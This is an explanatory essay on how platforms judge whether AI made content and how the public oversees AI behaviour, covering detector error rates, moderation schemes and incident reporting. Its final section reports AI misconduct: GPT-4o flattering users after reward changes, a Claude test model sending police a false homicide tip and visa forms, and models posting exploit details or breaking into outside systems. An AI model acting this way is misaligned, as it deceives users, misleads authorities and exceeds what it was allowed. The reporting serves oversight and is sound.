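The chance that a human wrote a flagged text depends on how many of the texts checked are AI-written, as well as on the detector's false-positive rate. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 human texts and catches 90% of AI texts. If 10% of a million posts are AI-written, it flags 90,000 AI posts and 90 human ones, so about one flag in 1,000 is wrong. If only 0.1% are AI-written, it flags 900 AI posts and about 100 human ones, so about one flag in ten is wrong. The organiser of a romance-book community overlooks this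 in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, and says that if Pangram calls a text AI, there is only a one in 10,000 chance that a human wrote it.

Even so, a Pangram flag is far stronger evidence than a forum's opinion, since the detector in this example has a likelihood ratio of 9,000. But a flag cannot show whether the use of AI broke a rule or who used it, which is what Ballard disputes about her novel.

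A "human" result gives an accused writer much weaker evidence. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 language models rewrite scientific abstracts, and Pangram missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on the model. An accuser who thinks there is a 50% chance that a text is AI-written should lower that to about 6% after a "human" result if the suspected model is GPT-5, the easiest to catch, but only to 44% if it is Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the hardest. People can also disguise AI text. In *Substack's AI Detector and the Return of the Witch Hunt*, Illingworth describes a demonstration in which a free "humanising" tool changed a post's Pangram score from 100% AI to 100% human.

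Both sides can also try several detectors and cite the one that supports them. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to retest 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled AI, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human. The comparison cannot show which detector was right.

### A conference that relied on a detector

NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, used Pangram to enforce its rule that people must substantially write the papers in its 2026 position-paper track. The organisers divided each paper into passages of about 100 words and calculated the share that Pangram flagged (NeurIPS, 2026). They rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, with no ordinary right of appeal. Researchers who had submitted another 123 papers had until 15 June to prove that they had followed the rule.

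The organisers based 77 of the 178 rejections only on the score, which was at least 90%. For the other 101, they accepted lower scores alongside other evidence, such as that an author had submitted several solo papers or had declared that they used no AI.

The organisers first tested the method on 159 papers that another conference had accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT. None scored 50% or more with Pangram's standard, longer passages. The organisers also tried a dozen uses of AI on passages from ten papers, and the permitted kinds of editing did not trigger a flag. These tests make it unlikely that Pangram wrongly flagged many papers written entirely by people. But passages from ten papers are too few to show that it never flags permitted editing, and the organisers acknowledge that responsible and irresponsible heavy users of AI are often indistinguishable.

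To save one of the other 123 papers, its authors had to supply an online version history and identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final paper. They then had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that a person had checked its work. This test is more relevant than a live drawing because it concerns the disputed work itself. But authors with the highest scores had no routine way to offer the same evidence.

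### Who should have to prove it?

Critics object that such procedures reverse the burden of proof. Columbia Journalism Review quotes a content creator who called Substack's tool "guilty until proven human". The accused has to reconstruct weeks of private work to answer an accusation that required only a suspicion or a click. This puts honest people at a disadvantage if they keep poor records or cannot perform on camera. Illingworth told 404 Media that using detectors starts from suspicion and leaves no room for a conversation between writers and readers.

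One reply is that buyers and readers need some help from the maker to protect themselves. One of the accused artists in Shen and colleagues' study sympathised with buyers who happily post a picture they have paid for, only for strangers to tell them it is AI. Liu, who criticises the "witch-hunt" against artists, also says that customers have a right to the human work they paid for. According to McPhee, Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, argues that hidden AI use undermines trust in authorship and so threatens writers' livelihoods. The NeurIPS organisers add that AI-written submissions shift the work of checking onto reviewers, and that the research community should not bear the burden of sorting responsible AI use from irresponsible use.

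This is a good reason to ask makers for records, but a weaker reason to treat missing records as proof of guilt. Timing also matters. A buyer can ask every artist for a sketch and some work-in-progress images before paying, which accuses no one and lets the artist know what to keep. After an accusation, the same request may be impossible to meet. NeurIPS announced its limits on AI use before authors submitted their papers but asked for version histories only afterwards. The organisers said they might consider equivalent evidence, but an author whose program kept no history could have followed the rule and still been unable to prove it.

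## How can platforms act on reports without rewarding abuse?

NeurIPS had about 300 doubtful papers and could ask some authors for version histories. A large forum gets too many reports to investigate that thoroughly, so its moderators need a quicker way to decide which ones deserve action. The easiest is to count reports, but as the earlier example showed, a fixed threshold often lets ten people hide a post by agreeing to report it.

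### What moderators do now

On Reddit, volunteers do most of this work. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 moderators of communities that restrict AI content. Twelve of them looked for telltale patterns in the text or image. Six also checked the account for signs such as a sudden change in writing style, and four used their knowledge of the subject to spot errors. A moderator of r/museum, an art forum, would be suspicious of a sixteenth-century French painter nobody had heard of. An unknown name is better evidence than an odd phrase because another moderator can look it up, although people also invent things.

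Six moderators pasted posts into detection software but did not trust it much. On r/WritingPrompts, where members practise writing fiction, one detector flagged every poem. A moderator of r/ChangeMyView described several layers of checks, which always included trying to talk to the user. Another moderator, from a forum for simple explanations, said the team might watch an account for a while before banning anyone.

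Seven of the 15 moderators relied on members to help find AI posts. But a moderator of a political forum said that the mere possibility of AI text leads members to accuse each other, which breaks the forum's rules on civility. Moderators therefore want members to report their suspicions privately instead of posting them in the comments.

These interviews took place in summer 2023, and both the models and the detectors have changed since. Most of the moderators were confident in their methods and unaware that those methods might be biased, which is probably still true. They rarely learn which AI posts they missed, and someone they wrongly ban may leave without objecting, so moderators get little of the feedback that made the Czech participants' confidence more trustworthy.

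Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, tries to keep suspicions of AI use out of its comments. On 11 March 2026 it banned comments generated or edited by AI, according to AIToolly (2026). Under its guidelines, members should flag a bad comment instead of replying to it. Its moderator, dang, wrote in 2025 that flagging or downvoting a suspected AI comment is fine, but that "calling out" the author is more of a grey area because there are many ways to get it wrong. He added that he had just misjudged a case himself.

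Private flags spare the accused a public argument, but a moderator can't tell from a flag what the problem is. In July 2026 dang said the site would probably start asking people why they flagged a post, with suspected AI as one of the choices. A member then asked whether AI-written articles, as opposed to comments, were against the rules, and dang said he didn't know yet.

In 2026, dang wrote that it is "impossible to know for sure" whether a comment is AI-generated, but that the site is being flooded and its members feel strongly about the problem. In most of the cases he had traced, the user had run their text through something like a grammar checker and did not think of it as AI editing. These cases may not be typical, but they suggest that a flag can correctly identify AI-edited text even when the user wrote the comment and did not mean to break a rule.

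The policy has not stopped public accusations. In May 2026 shantnutiwari complained in *How do we handle the rise of low quality "This is LLM* that every popular post attracts comments calling it AI-written, often from people who just dislike the post. Such hostility can harm a forum. According to dang, a lack of new users is a bigger threat to the site than falling quality, and harsh replies drive away people who are nervous about their English.

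A moderator of the Swift programming language forum took a firmer line in *AI posts on this website*, a March 2026 discussion. After one member publicly accused another of posting AI text, the moderator called the accusation unacceptable and told members to flag suspected AI posts or write to the moderators privately, and then ignore the account. He tries to err on the side of not accusing a real person, even if that means leaving some AI posts up. The accused member said he had written every word himself. He had already deleted the post at the request of the person he was trying to help.

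### How Wikipedia separates the text from the editor

English Wikipedia banned AI-generated article text on 20 March 2026, with exceptions for light copyediting and translation. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that AI-related reports had been overwhelming editors. Adair's (2026) *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* reports that more than 40 editors discussed the new rule and overwhelmingly supported it.

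The evidence an editor needs depends on the action they plan to take. Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, style alone does not justify sanctions against a person, because some people write like a language model. Editors should also consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies and look at the person's other recent edits.

Removing text is easier. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, once text is certain or nearly certain to be AI-generated, nobody has to list its specific faults, and anyone who wants to keep it must show that it complies with policy. A footnote adds that editors very often can't be that certain. Suspected articles normally go through a public deletion discussion. An administrator can delete a page without a discussion only in exceptional cases, for instance if the text still contains a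 chatbot's remark to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on".

This fits the decision rule from the section on wrongful accusations, which requires stronger evidence for more severe penalties. An innocent editor can rewrite a deleted paragraph but can't keep contributing after a ban.

Wikipedia also tries to prevent disputes. Since 24 September 2026, its visual editor has warned people who paste in text with hidden data from a major chatbot. A well-meaning newcomer then learns the rule before anyone has a reason to report them, although someone determined to cheat can remove the data before pasting.

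### The Stack Exchange strike

Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, had a public conflict over how far to trust moderators' judgement. Volunteer moderators had been removing suspected ChatGPT answers and suspending the people who posted them. On 29 May 2023, the company sharply restricted this with a new policy for moderators. Stack Exchange (2023) justified the policy by citing an internal study of AI detectors on the network's posts, which had found "egregious false detection rates".

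Many moderators went on strike over the policy and the company's failure to consult them. The company's vice president of community, Philippe Beaudette, told DevClass that 11% of moderators had stopped some of their work. He later told IT Brew that the figure was 22% (*Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow*, 2023). A representative of the strikers replied that the 127 moderators involved included most of the network's busiest teams.

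The company mainly argued that moderators were suspending innocent newcomers. Beaudette said that the use of detectors had coincided with a dramatic rise in suspensions of users who had posted little or nothing before, and that moderators had summarily suspended people who had posted original questions and answers. The company also reported an unusual number of appeals in which it could not verify the moderator's reasons. In a later post, *GPT on the platform*, Philippe suggested that wrongful suspensions might partly explain why fewer people were answering questions.

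The moderators replied that they never relied on a detector alone. A decision based on several kinds of evidence should have a lower error rate than the detector, so the detector's failures did not show that the suspensions were wrong. In *Dear CEO, please stop disparaging the moderators in the press*, CDR accused the company of conflating the two error rates.

The moderators were right about this. Suspensions of new users would also rise if people were opening accounts to paste in ChatGPT answers. If the company cannot verify a moderator's reasons on appeal, the moderator kept poor records or had weak evidence, but the user may still have broken the rules. But the moderators had not measured their own error rate, and combining several cues helps less than they assumed if the cues tend to fail on the same posts.

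The company could have tested the moderators by mixing answers written before ChatGPT with AI answers it had generated itself, then asking them to judge each one by their usual methods. Instead, the two sides argued about suspensions without being able to settle which were justified. The company eventually replaced the policy with an interim one.

### Giving reliable reporters more weight

If a platform can't investigate every report, it can at least pay more attention to people whose earlier reports turned out to be right. Suppose moderators upheld 18 of someone's 20 reports. Twenty is a small sample, so a common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The estimated reliability is then 19/22, or about 86%, which means odds of 19 to 3 that a report is right. The report's weight is the natural logarithm of those odds:

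ln(19/3) ≈ 1.85

A new account has only the two imaginary reports, so its odds are even and its weight is ln(1) = 0.

| Reports upheld | Estimated reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None sent yet | 50% | 0 |
| 1 of 1 | 67% | 0.69 |
| 18 of 20 | 86% | 1.85 |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 2.15 |
| 5 of 20 | 27% | −0.98 |

Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their weights, which are logarithms, can be added. Five hundred new accounts have a combined weight of zero, which makes a stock of dormant accounts useless for mass reporting.

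The negative weight in the last row would make reports from unreliable people count in a post's favour. Someone could then protect their own AI-written posts by having accounts with bad records report them, so a platform should treat negative weights as zero.

Attackers can also earn a good record by reporting obvious spam. After 18 correct reports out of 20, an account can send a false report with a weight of 1.85. Three such accounts have a total weight of 5.5, equivalent to odds of about 250 to 1. On a forum where a tenth of the posts are AI-written, a system that fully trusted these reports would raise the probability that the post is AI-written from 10% to 97%. Keeping a separate record for each type of report would help, since an account that is good at spotting spam is not necessarily any better at recognising AI text. The platform could also cap the total weight of accounts that often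 report the same targets.

For accusations of AI use, though, a reporter's record is doubtful evidence of accuracy, because an upheld report only means that a moderator agreed. A moderator can check a spam report by following the link and seeing that it leads to a shop, but may judge AI authorship by the same unreliable cue the reporter used. If a member reports every post with em dashes to a moderator who distrusts em dashes, the member will soon have an excellent record even if many of the accusations are wrong.

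A platform can estimate how reliable its raters are without checking individual answers, but only under strong assumptions. Ghosh, Kale and McAfee proved this in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2011). In their model, every item is either good or bad, and every rater has a fixed but unknown chance of judging an item correctly. Raters make mistakes independently. The platform must also know of one person who is right more than half the time, because without any knowledge of the raters, no method can beat a random guess. Under these conditions, their algorithm's error rate falls quickly towards zero as ratings accumulate.

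Three raters are enough to show why this is possible. If raters 1 and 2 are right with probabilities *p*1 and *p*2, they agree with probability

(1 + (2*p*1 − 1)(2*p*2 − 1)) / 2

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If p₁ is the probability that rater 1 is right, then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so p₁ is either 90% or 10%. The same calculation gives 80% or 20% for rater 2 and 70% or 30% for rater 3. The raters would agree equally often whether they were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time or 10%, 20% and 30%, so the platform needs to know that at least one of them is better than chance.

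The calculation fails when raters share a mistake. If all three call a post AI whenever it contains an em dash, they agree every time, and the formula rates each of them as 100% accurate, even if em dashes are no evidence of AI use. Ghosh and colleagues also found that the algorithm gets worse as more raters try to manipulate the result.

### Requiring agreement between opponents

Community Notes, X's system for attaching corrections to posts, deals with the risk that one faction will outvote everyone else. Contributors rate each other's notes, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The core of the model predicts the rating that contributor *u* gives to note *n*:

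predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generously the contributor tends to rate, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the contributor and the note. *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. The software finds the values that best match the actual ratings, with a penalty that discourages large values. It infers viewpoints from which contributors like the same notes, so it doesn't need data on who is left-wing or right-wing. In the version that Twitter published in 2022, a note appeared if its *i*ₙ reached 0.40. X has since added more models and checks.

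Suppose 90 of a note's 100 raters belong to one camp, with a viewpoint of 1, and 10 to the other, with a viewpoint of −1. Everyone in the larger camp rates the note helpful (1) and everyone in the smaller camp rates it unhelpful (0), so its raw approval is 90%. If we leave out generosity and the penalty on large values, the model fits these ratings with a note viewpoint of 0.5 and a shared score, μ + *i*ₙ, of 0.5. A second note that 70% of each camp finds helpful has a viewpoint of 0 and a shared score of 0.7. The second note scores higher despite its lower raw approval, and recruiting another 900 people from the larger camp would not change that.

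This protects well against an ordinary brigade. Attackers could still build accounts that appear to belong to both camps, but they would have to rate many other notes first. The drawback is that most notes never appear. *The Synthetic Media Shift* cites a 2025 study in which only about 11.5% of proposed notes were published, and the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 58% of all notes.

The same paper compares notes on AI-generated media with notes on other misleading pictures and videos, using data up to January 2026.

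| | Median hours to first note | Posts on which contributors reached agreement | Notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos | 11.3 | 36.2% | 81.4% |
| Real videos with false captions | 9.1 | 29.5% | 71.1% |
| AI-generated images | 11.7 | 30.5% | 69.4% |
| Edited images | 8.5 | 30.4% | 70.5% |
| Real images with false captions | 9.4 | 28.4% | 66.8% |

AI-generated videos get notes more slowly, but contributors then agree more often. Images show almost no such advantage, and notes on edited images are rated helpful slightly more often. The paper suggests that AI media contain visible flaws that convince people once they look.

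However, agreement does not show that the notes are accurate. The researchers sorted posts into these categories partly by what the notes said about them, so a genuine video that a note wrongly called AI-generated could count as AI-generated. They did not measure how often this happens.

Contributors may also agree because they consult the same software. Grok, the chatbot built into X, accounts for 47% of the references to named AI systems in the notes on images, and many notes link to its replies. When the researchers tested a version of Grok, it recognised 52% of AI-generated images and mistook 21% of authentic ones for AI. These figures are approximate because the test used the community's own notes as the correct answers. If two political opponents both ask Grok about a photograph and get the same wrong answer, the model that scores notes will count their agreement as unusually strong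 evidence.

The formula cannot correct a cue that everyone misreads. If 80% of each camp thinks a strangely lit hand proves a real photograph is fake, the note making that claim gets a shared score of 0.8. Weighting reporters by their record has the same weakness when moderators share the mistake. Both methods can stop a faction or a crowd of new accounts from deciding the outcome, but neither shows who made the work.

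### Juries and appeals

A randomly chosen jury is also hard for a group to control. If 30 of a forum's 3,000 eligible members are conspiring, a jury of 12 will include 0.12 of them on average, and the chance that they hold a majority is negligible. In the livestreamed drawing contests, by contrast, voters choose to take part and can read each other's comments. Jurors could give their verdicts separately before any discussion, so that they can't copy each other.

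Random selection doesn't remove shared mistakes, but a stricter voting rule can limit the damage. In the earlier example, each judge is right about straightforward pictures 75% of the time and about misleading ones only 30% of the time.

| Votes needed to penalise | Straightforward AI pictures penalised | Misleading real pictures penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 95% | 88% |
| 10 of 12 | 39% | 25% |

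Requiring ten of twelve votes would protect most owners of real photographs that look AI-made, but the jury would miss more than half of the straightforward AI pictures. That trade-off may be sensible when the penalty is a permanent ban, but not when the platform would only add a label or ask the artist a question. Each jury also takes up twelve people's time, so a forum could not use one for every report.

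An appeal works best if the second reviewer has evidence the first did not, such as the artist's drafts. A reviewer who looks at the same picture and also believes that odd hands are a sign of AI will usually repeat the mistake. Appeals also help only if people use them. YouTube uploaders won most of their disputes over automated copyright claims in 2025, but they disputed only about 0.5% of the claims, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong.

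Timing matters as much as the final verdict. If a platform hides a post as soon as the reports arrive and restores it three days later, the attackers have succeeded, because most posts get their readers in the first few hours. If the only concern about a post is whether AI made it, the platform can leave it up until someone has reviewed it, so that mass reporting leads to a quicker review at most. Urgent threats and sexual deepfakes need faster action, but the reason to remove them is mainly the harm they cause, whoever or whatever made them.

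### Punishing and trusting accusers

Penalizing every wrong report would discourage abuse, but it would also silence honest people. If the penalty for a rejected report were nine times the reward for a correct one, reporting would be worthwhile only for someone more than 90% sure. Careful members would send few reports, while overconfident ones, like many inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study, would keep reporting.

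A platform can avoid this by punishing only reports that are plainly unreasonable, which it can often recognise without knowing who made the work. Examples include an accusation that ChatGPT wrote a book published in 2018, the same message sent to hundreds of authors, or 200 reports in an hour from someone who cannot have read 200 stories. A single false accusation from a jealous rival would usually go unpunished, because it looks like an honest mistake.

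The opposite approach is to give proven reporters priority. YouTube found far less abuse among users of its restricted copyright tools, though they still made many honest mistakes. For AI accusations, a platform could select people by testing them on works of known origin rather than relying on doubtful moderation records. The test would have to include many human works, because making no false accusations on just a few proves little. The platform would also have to repeat the test as models change, or it might keep trusting someone whose method no longer works, like Expert 3 in Russell and colleagues' study.

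### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, contains versions of several of these measures, but it exempts most small platforms from the three relevant articles.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, for free, when a platform removes or restricts their content or suspends their account. It covers decisions under the platform's own rules and decisions about illegal content, so an artist can complain if a site removes a picture for suspected AI use. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on a complaint, and software alone may not make it. People who sent a report can also complain if the platform rejects it. It is unclear whether Article 20 covers an AI label that leaves a picture fully visible. This may be a serious gap, because few of the platforms in Gao and colleagues' survey described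 an appeal process of their own.

Article 22 creates "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must handle first. A national regulator appoints them for their expertise, independence and accuracy, and can withdraw the status. But this priority applies only to reports of illegal content. Passing off an AI-made drawing as one's own usually breaks a site's rules or a contract with a buyer, so the status would help an artists' association little in most disputes.

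Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing reports from people who frequently send "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform must consider how many unfounded reports a person sent, what share of that person's reports were unfounded and, where possible, the person's intention. This rule would work against bots that accuse every author they find. But it covers the formal channels for reporting illegal content and for appeals, so it may not apply to someone who abuses an ordinary "undisclosed AI" button. It also doesn't apply to sincere accusers with bad judgement, because a report can be wrong without being manifestly unfounded.

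The Act makes platforms publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. It does not require a separate count of disputes over AI authorship, so these totals cannot show whether wrongly accused artists benefit.

### Rules about conduct and quality

Some communities try to avoid the question of authorship. The Swift forum had no rule against AI when its moderator intervened, and he removed AI posts as spam because most were advertising. Gao and colleagues found a similar approach on large platforms, where the most common policies apply existing content rules to AI-generated material and ask for disclosure. A moderator who removes a post for fake references or constant advertising doesn't have to decide whether a person wrote it, so a rival gains nothing by claiming that AI wrote it.

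LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, allows AI-written material that falls below its usual quality standard if members label it and put it in a collapsed section. This lets honest users share a chatbot's answer without pretending it is their own.

Rules on conduct are easier to enforce fairly than rules on quality. Anyone can count an account's posts or check whether a cited book exists. Quality is more subjective. Professional copy-editors, for example, could hardly agree on what counts as slop. Even so, a wrong decision about quality doesn't imply that the author lied.

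Such rules cannot replace a ban on AI where people value the human effort itself. In the Hacker News thread about "This is LLM" comments, one member argued that only quality matters. Another replied that if so, and if AI wrote better comments, the site should close all its accounts and let software hold the discussions. Similarly, the undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView caused a backlash even though their comments were persuasive.

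A moderator of r/WritingPrompts told Lloyd and colleagues that the forum exists for writers to practise their craft, which they don't do by feeding a prompt to ChatGPT. Even an excellent AI-written story would defeat that purpose, so moderators have to judge authorship. They can best limit the harm from their mistakes by asking writers about their stories before banning them.

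## What follows for oversight that relies on the public to judge AI behaviour?

Moderators ask forum members whether a person or an AI made a post, and AI companies similarly ask users how an AI system behaved, sometimes changing the system in response. Asking users makes sense because they hold far more conversations than any team of testers could read, and they use AI in ways the testers didn't think of. But like the forum members, most users are untrained, and few ever learn whether they were right.

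The public judges AI systems through at least five kinds of scheme.

| Scheme | What people judge | Who can check them | Weakness seen in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval buttons | Whether they liked an answer | The company, if it has other evidence | Users share a liking for agreement |
| Voting leaderboards | Which of two answers is better | Hardly anyone, as tastes differ | Coordinated votes |
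| User-led audits | Whether a system fails in a certain way | Anyone who can repeat the test | Attention goes to striking cases |
| Crowd annotation | Whether an answer is accurate, safe or well written | Experts or other annotators | Even trained judges disagree |
| Incident reports | Whether an AI system did harm | Whoever holds the system's logs | Nobody notices many of the incidents |

### Approval buttons and votes

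ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. In April 2025 these clicks contributed to a failure in GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. On 25 April OpenAI finished releasing an update that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

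OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness or safety. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

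A hypothetical example shows how a small change in weighting can have a large effect. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan, and the model writes a candid reply and a flattering one. The other signals give the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w*, the total scores are:

candid: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

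Training favours the flattering reply once the weight *w* exceeds one third. At a weight of 30%, the candid reply scores 0.71 and the flattering reply 0.69. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

It is unclear how much the clicks contributed to the real failure. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company gives no results for a version without the thumbs signal.

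User approval also misled OpenAI at the next stage. Before the release, the company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The users seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

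The trial could not correct the training because both relied on much the same measure. If people tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their clicks will do well in a trial that counts clicks, however many people take part. This is another case of correlated errors, and a few experts noticed what the larger group had missed.

User feedback did, however, help convince OpenAI within two days of the full release that something was wrong. A person may enjoy one flattering answer but complain after a few days of them. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

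Public leaderboards rely on similar preferences. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Such sites often turn the votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess, on which a model rated *R*A beats one rated *R*B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400))

Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one is more agreeable. If 10% of voters always choose the agreeable answer and the rest split evenly, the agreeable model wins 55% of the votes and leads by about 35 rating points. More votes would make the estimate of that lead more precise, but the lead still wouldn't reflect greater accuracy. Researchers have also shown that people who can recognise a model's answers can move it up or down the rankings by voting together.

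### Users who check answers together

In a user-led audit, users look for faults in a system and share what they find. In 2020, Twitter users posted test pictures suggesting that the site's automatic cropping tool preferred white faces to Black ones. Twitter's researchers then tested the tool systematically and in 2021 reported departures from equal treatment of 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women.

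The users had found a real fault, and the company largely stopped cropping pictures automatically. But the pictures that spread widely didn't reliably show how large the fault was. If thousands of people each try a picture and share only the results that look unfair, a slight bias will look much larger than it is. The widely shared pictures were also mostly about race, although the gap between men and women was larger than the racial gap.

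The Twitter audit worked partly because anyone could upload two faces and look at the result. A legal answer is much harder for an amateur to check. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines 153 Reddit posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in which people described using AI for their own legal problems. The posters mentioned checking the advice independently, for example with a second AI model, an official source or a lawyer, in only 17.3% of the posts. In 30 posts (19.6%), they showed the advice to other Reddit members while they could still change course. The true shares may be higher, since people don't describe everything they do.

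The posts attracted 5,341 reactions, 4,993 of them from people rather than bots, spammers or moderators. About 95% of the human reactions were in forums about AI products, where 11.3% discussed the substance of the legal problem, compared with 65.9% in the legal forums.

Members of the two kinds of forum also doubted different things. Those in the AI forums questioned whether a post was genuine 381 times, while those in the legal forums did so once. Some of this suspicion was reasonable, because Owens and colleagues found spam among the reactions and could not rule out hidden advertising among the posts. But questioning a post's authenticity does not check the AI's legal advice, which can be good or bad whether or not the post is genuine.

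A language model sorted the reactions, though its labels agreed fairly well with those of legal researchers. Owens and colleagues did not grade the advice, so they cannot show which forums judged it better. The users' own stories are not enough to show this either. Good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by at least ten to one, but people may prefer to post about their victories, and someone who loses a case may never learn that the AI's advice was to blame.

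Some errors are easy to check. One lawyer reported that GPT-4 had invented nine of the ten cases it cited in a motion, which anyone with access to a legal database could confirm. It is harder to decide whether a letter to a landlord was too aggressive.

Companies also pay large numbers of people to label AI answers, which is known as crowd annotation. Payment and written instructions should make these workers more careful than a passing visitor, but they don't guarantee agreement. Owens and colleagues had two doctoral researchers in law label 30 of the posts separately, using the same instructions. Of the labels that either researcher used for how a user had checked the advice, both chose about 75%. For the type of risk, such as invented law or harmful guidance, the figure was only 36%. The sample was small, and the researchers were labelling posts about AI advice, not the AI's answers. Still,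 if two legal researchers disagree this much about what went wrong, a majority vote among untrained annotators is probably not a reliable way to decide.

### Incident reports and the false police tip

An incident report describes harm or misbehaviour that has already happened. Anyone can submit one to the AI Incident Database, which numbers each event. *Incident 1613*, for example, concerns an early version of the model Claude Mythos Preview that reportedly posted details of a security exploit on public websites during a test by its developer, Anthropic. Like any such collection, the database contains only incidents that someone noticed and connected with AI.

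A case from Philadelphia shows how much this can leave out. In July 2026 Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that it claimed to recall seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

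The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The spam label kept a false lead away from detectives, but it also meant nobody asked where the tip had come from. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the cause in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay unacceptable.

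A public reporting system could hardly have caught this incident sooner, because no user was present and the police had no sign that an AI system was involved. Even a detective who read the tip would probably have assumed it was a person's mistake or hoax. The case also shows how easy it has become to produce a false report, since a model made this one unprompted.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip, describes it as one of several kinds of unintended action with minimal real-world impact. In another case, a test model submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department through a public form, one in May and 19 in August, according to an official cited in Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026). The department processed none of them.

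Aydogan also reports that a White House task force responded by requiring AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. This puts the duty on the organisations that hold the logs, which makes sense when outsiders cannot recognise an incident. But it depends on companies noticing and admitting their own failures, and the task force specified no penalties.

Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the company does. In April 2026, someone tipped off Anthropic about contractors at outside firms who labelled data for it. The company confirmed that a few of them had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models for unassigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The access had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about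 it, so one report with checkable details was more useful than many vague ones.

### How far the comparison with content policing holds

Public oversight of AI resembles forum policing in several ways. Serious harm is probably rare in most uses of AI. Users judge by the same cues, such as a confident tone or a pleasant manner. Some participants have a motive to mislead, because a company gains from a high leaderboard rank and its rivals gain if it drops. Clicking a button or filling in a form takes almost no effort. The earlier findings on base rates, shared errors and mass reporting should therefore apply to AI oversight too, though the exact error rates from forums may not.

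The comparison is weaker when the dispute is about what a system did. A novelist usually has no complete record of how they wrote a book, but an AI company can keep every prompt, answer and action. Anthropic's logs recorded which model had sent the police tip and what instructions it had received. A developer can also repeat the situation many times, which isn't possible with the writing of a novel. If a model fails in 2% of attempts at a task, it has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

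Logs help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic discovered that set while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

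Novaknown dates the discovery of the police tip to almost three weeks after Anthropic published this result. The two are consistent, because Anthropic considers the tip much less severe, but finding no problems of one kind is not evidence that there are no others. Outsiders also have to trust that the company searched properly and disclosed what it found.

Logs cannot settle every dispute, either. Even when they show exactly what GPT-4o told a user who was thinking of quitting a job, people may disagree about whether the answer was kind or irresponsible, just as they disagree about whether a piece of prose is slop.

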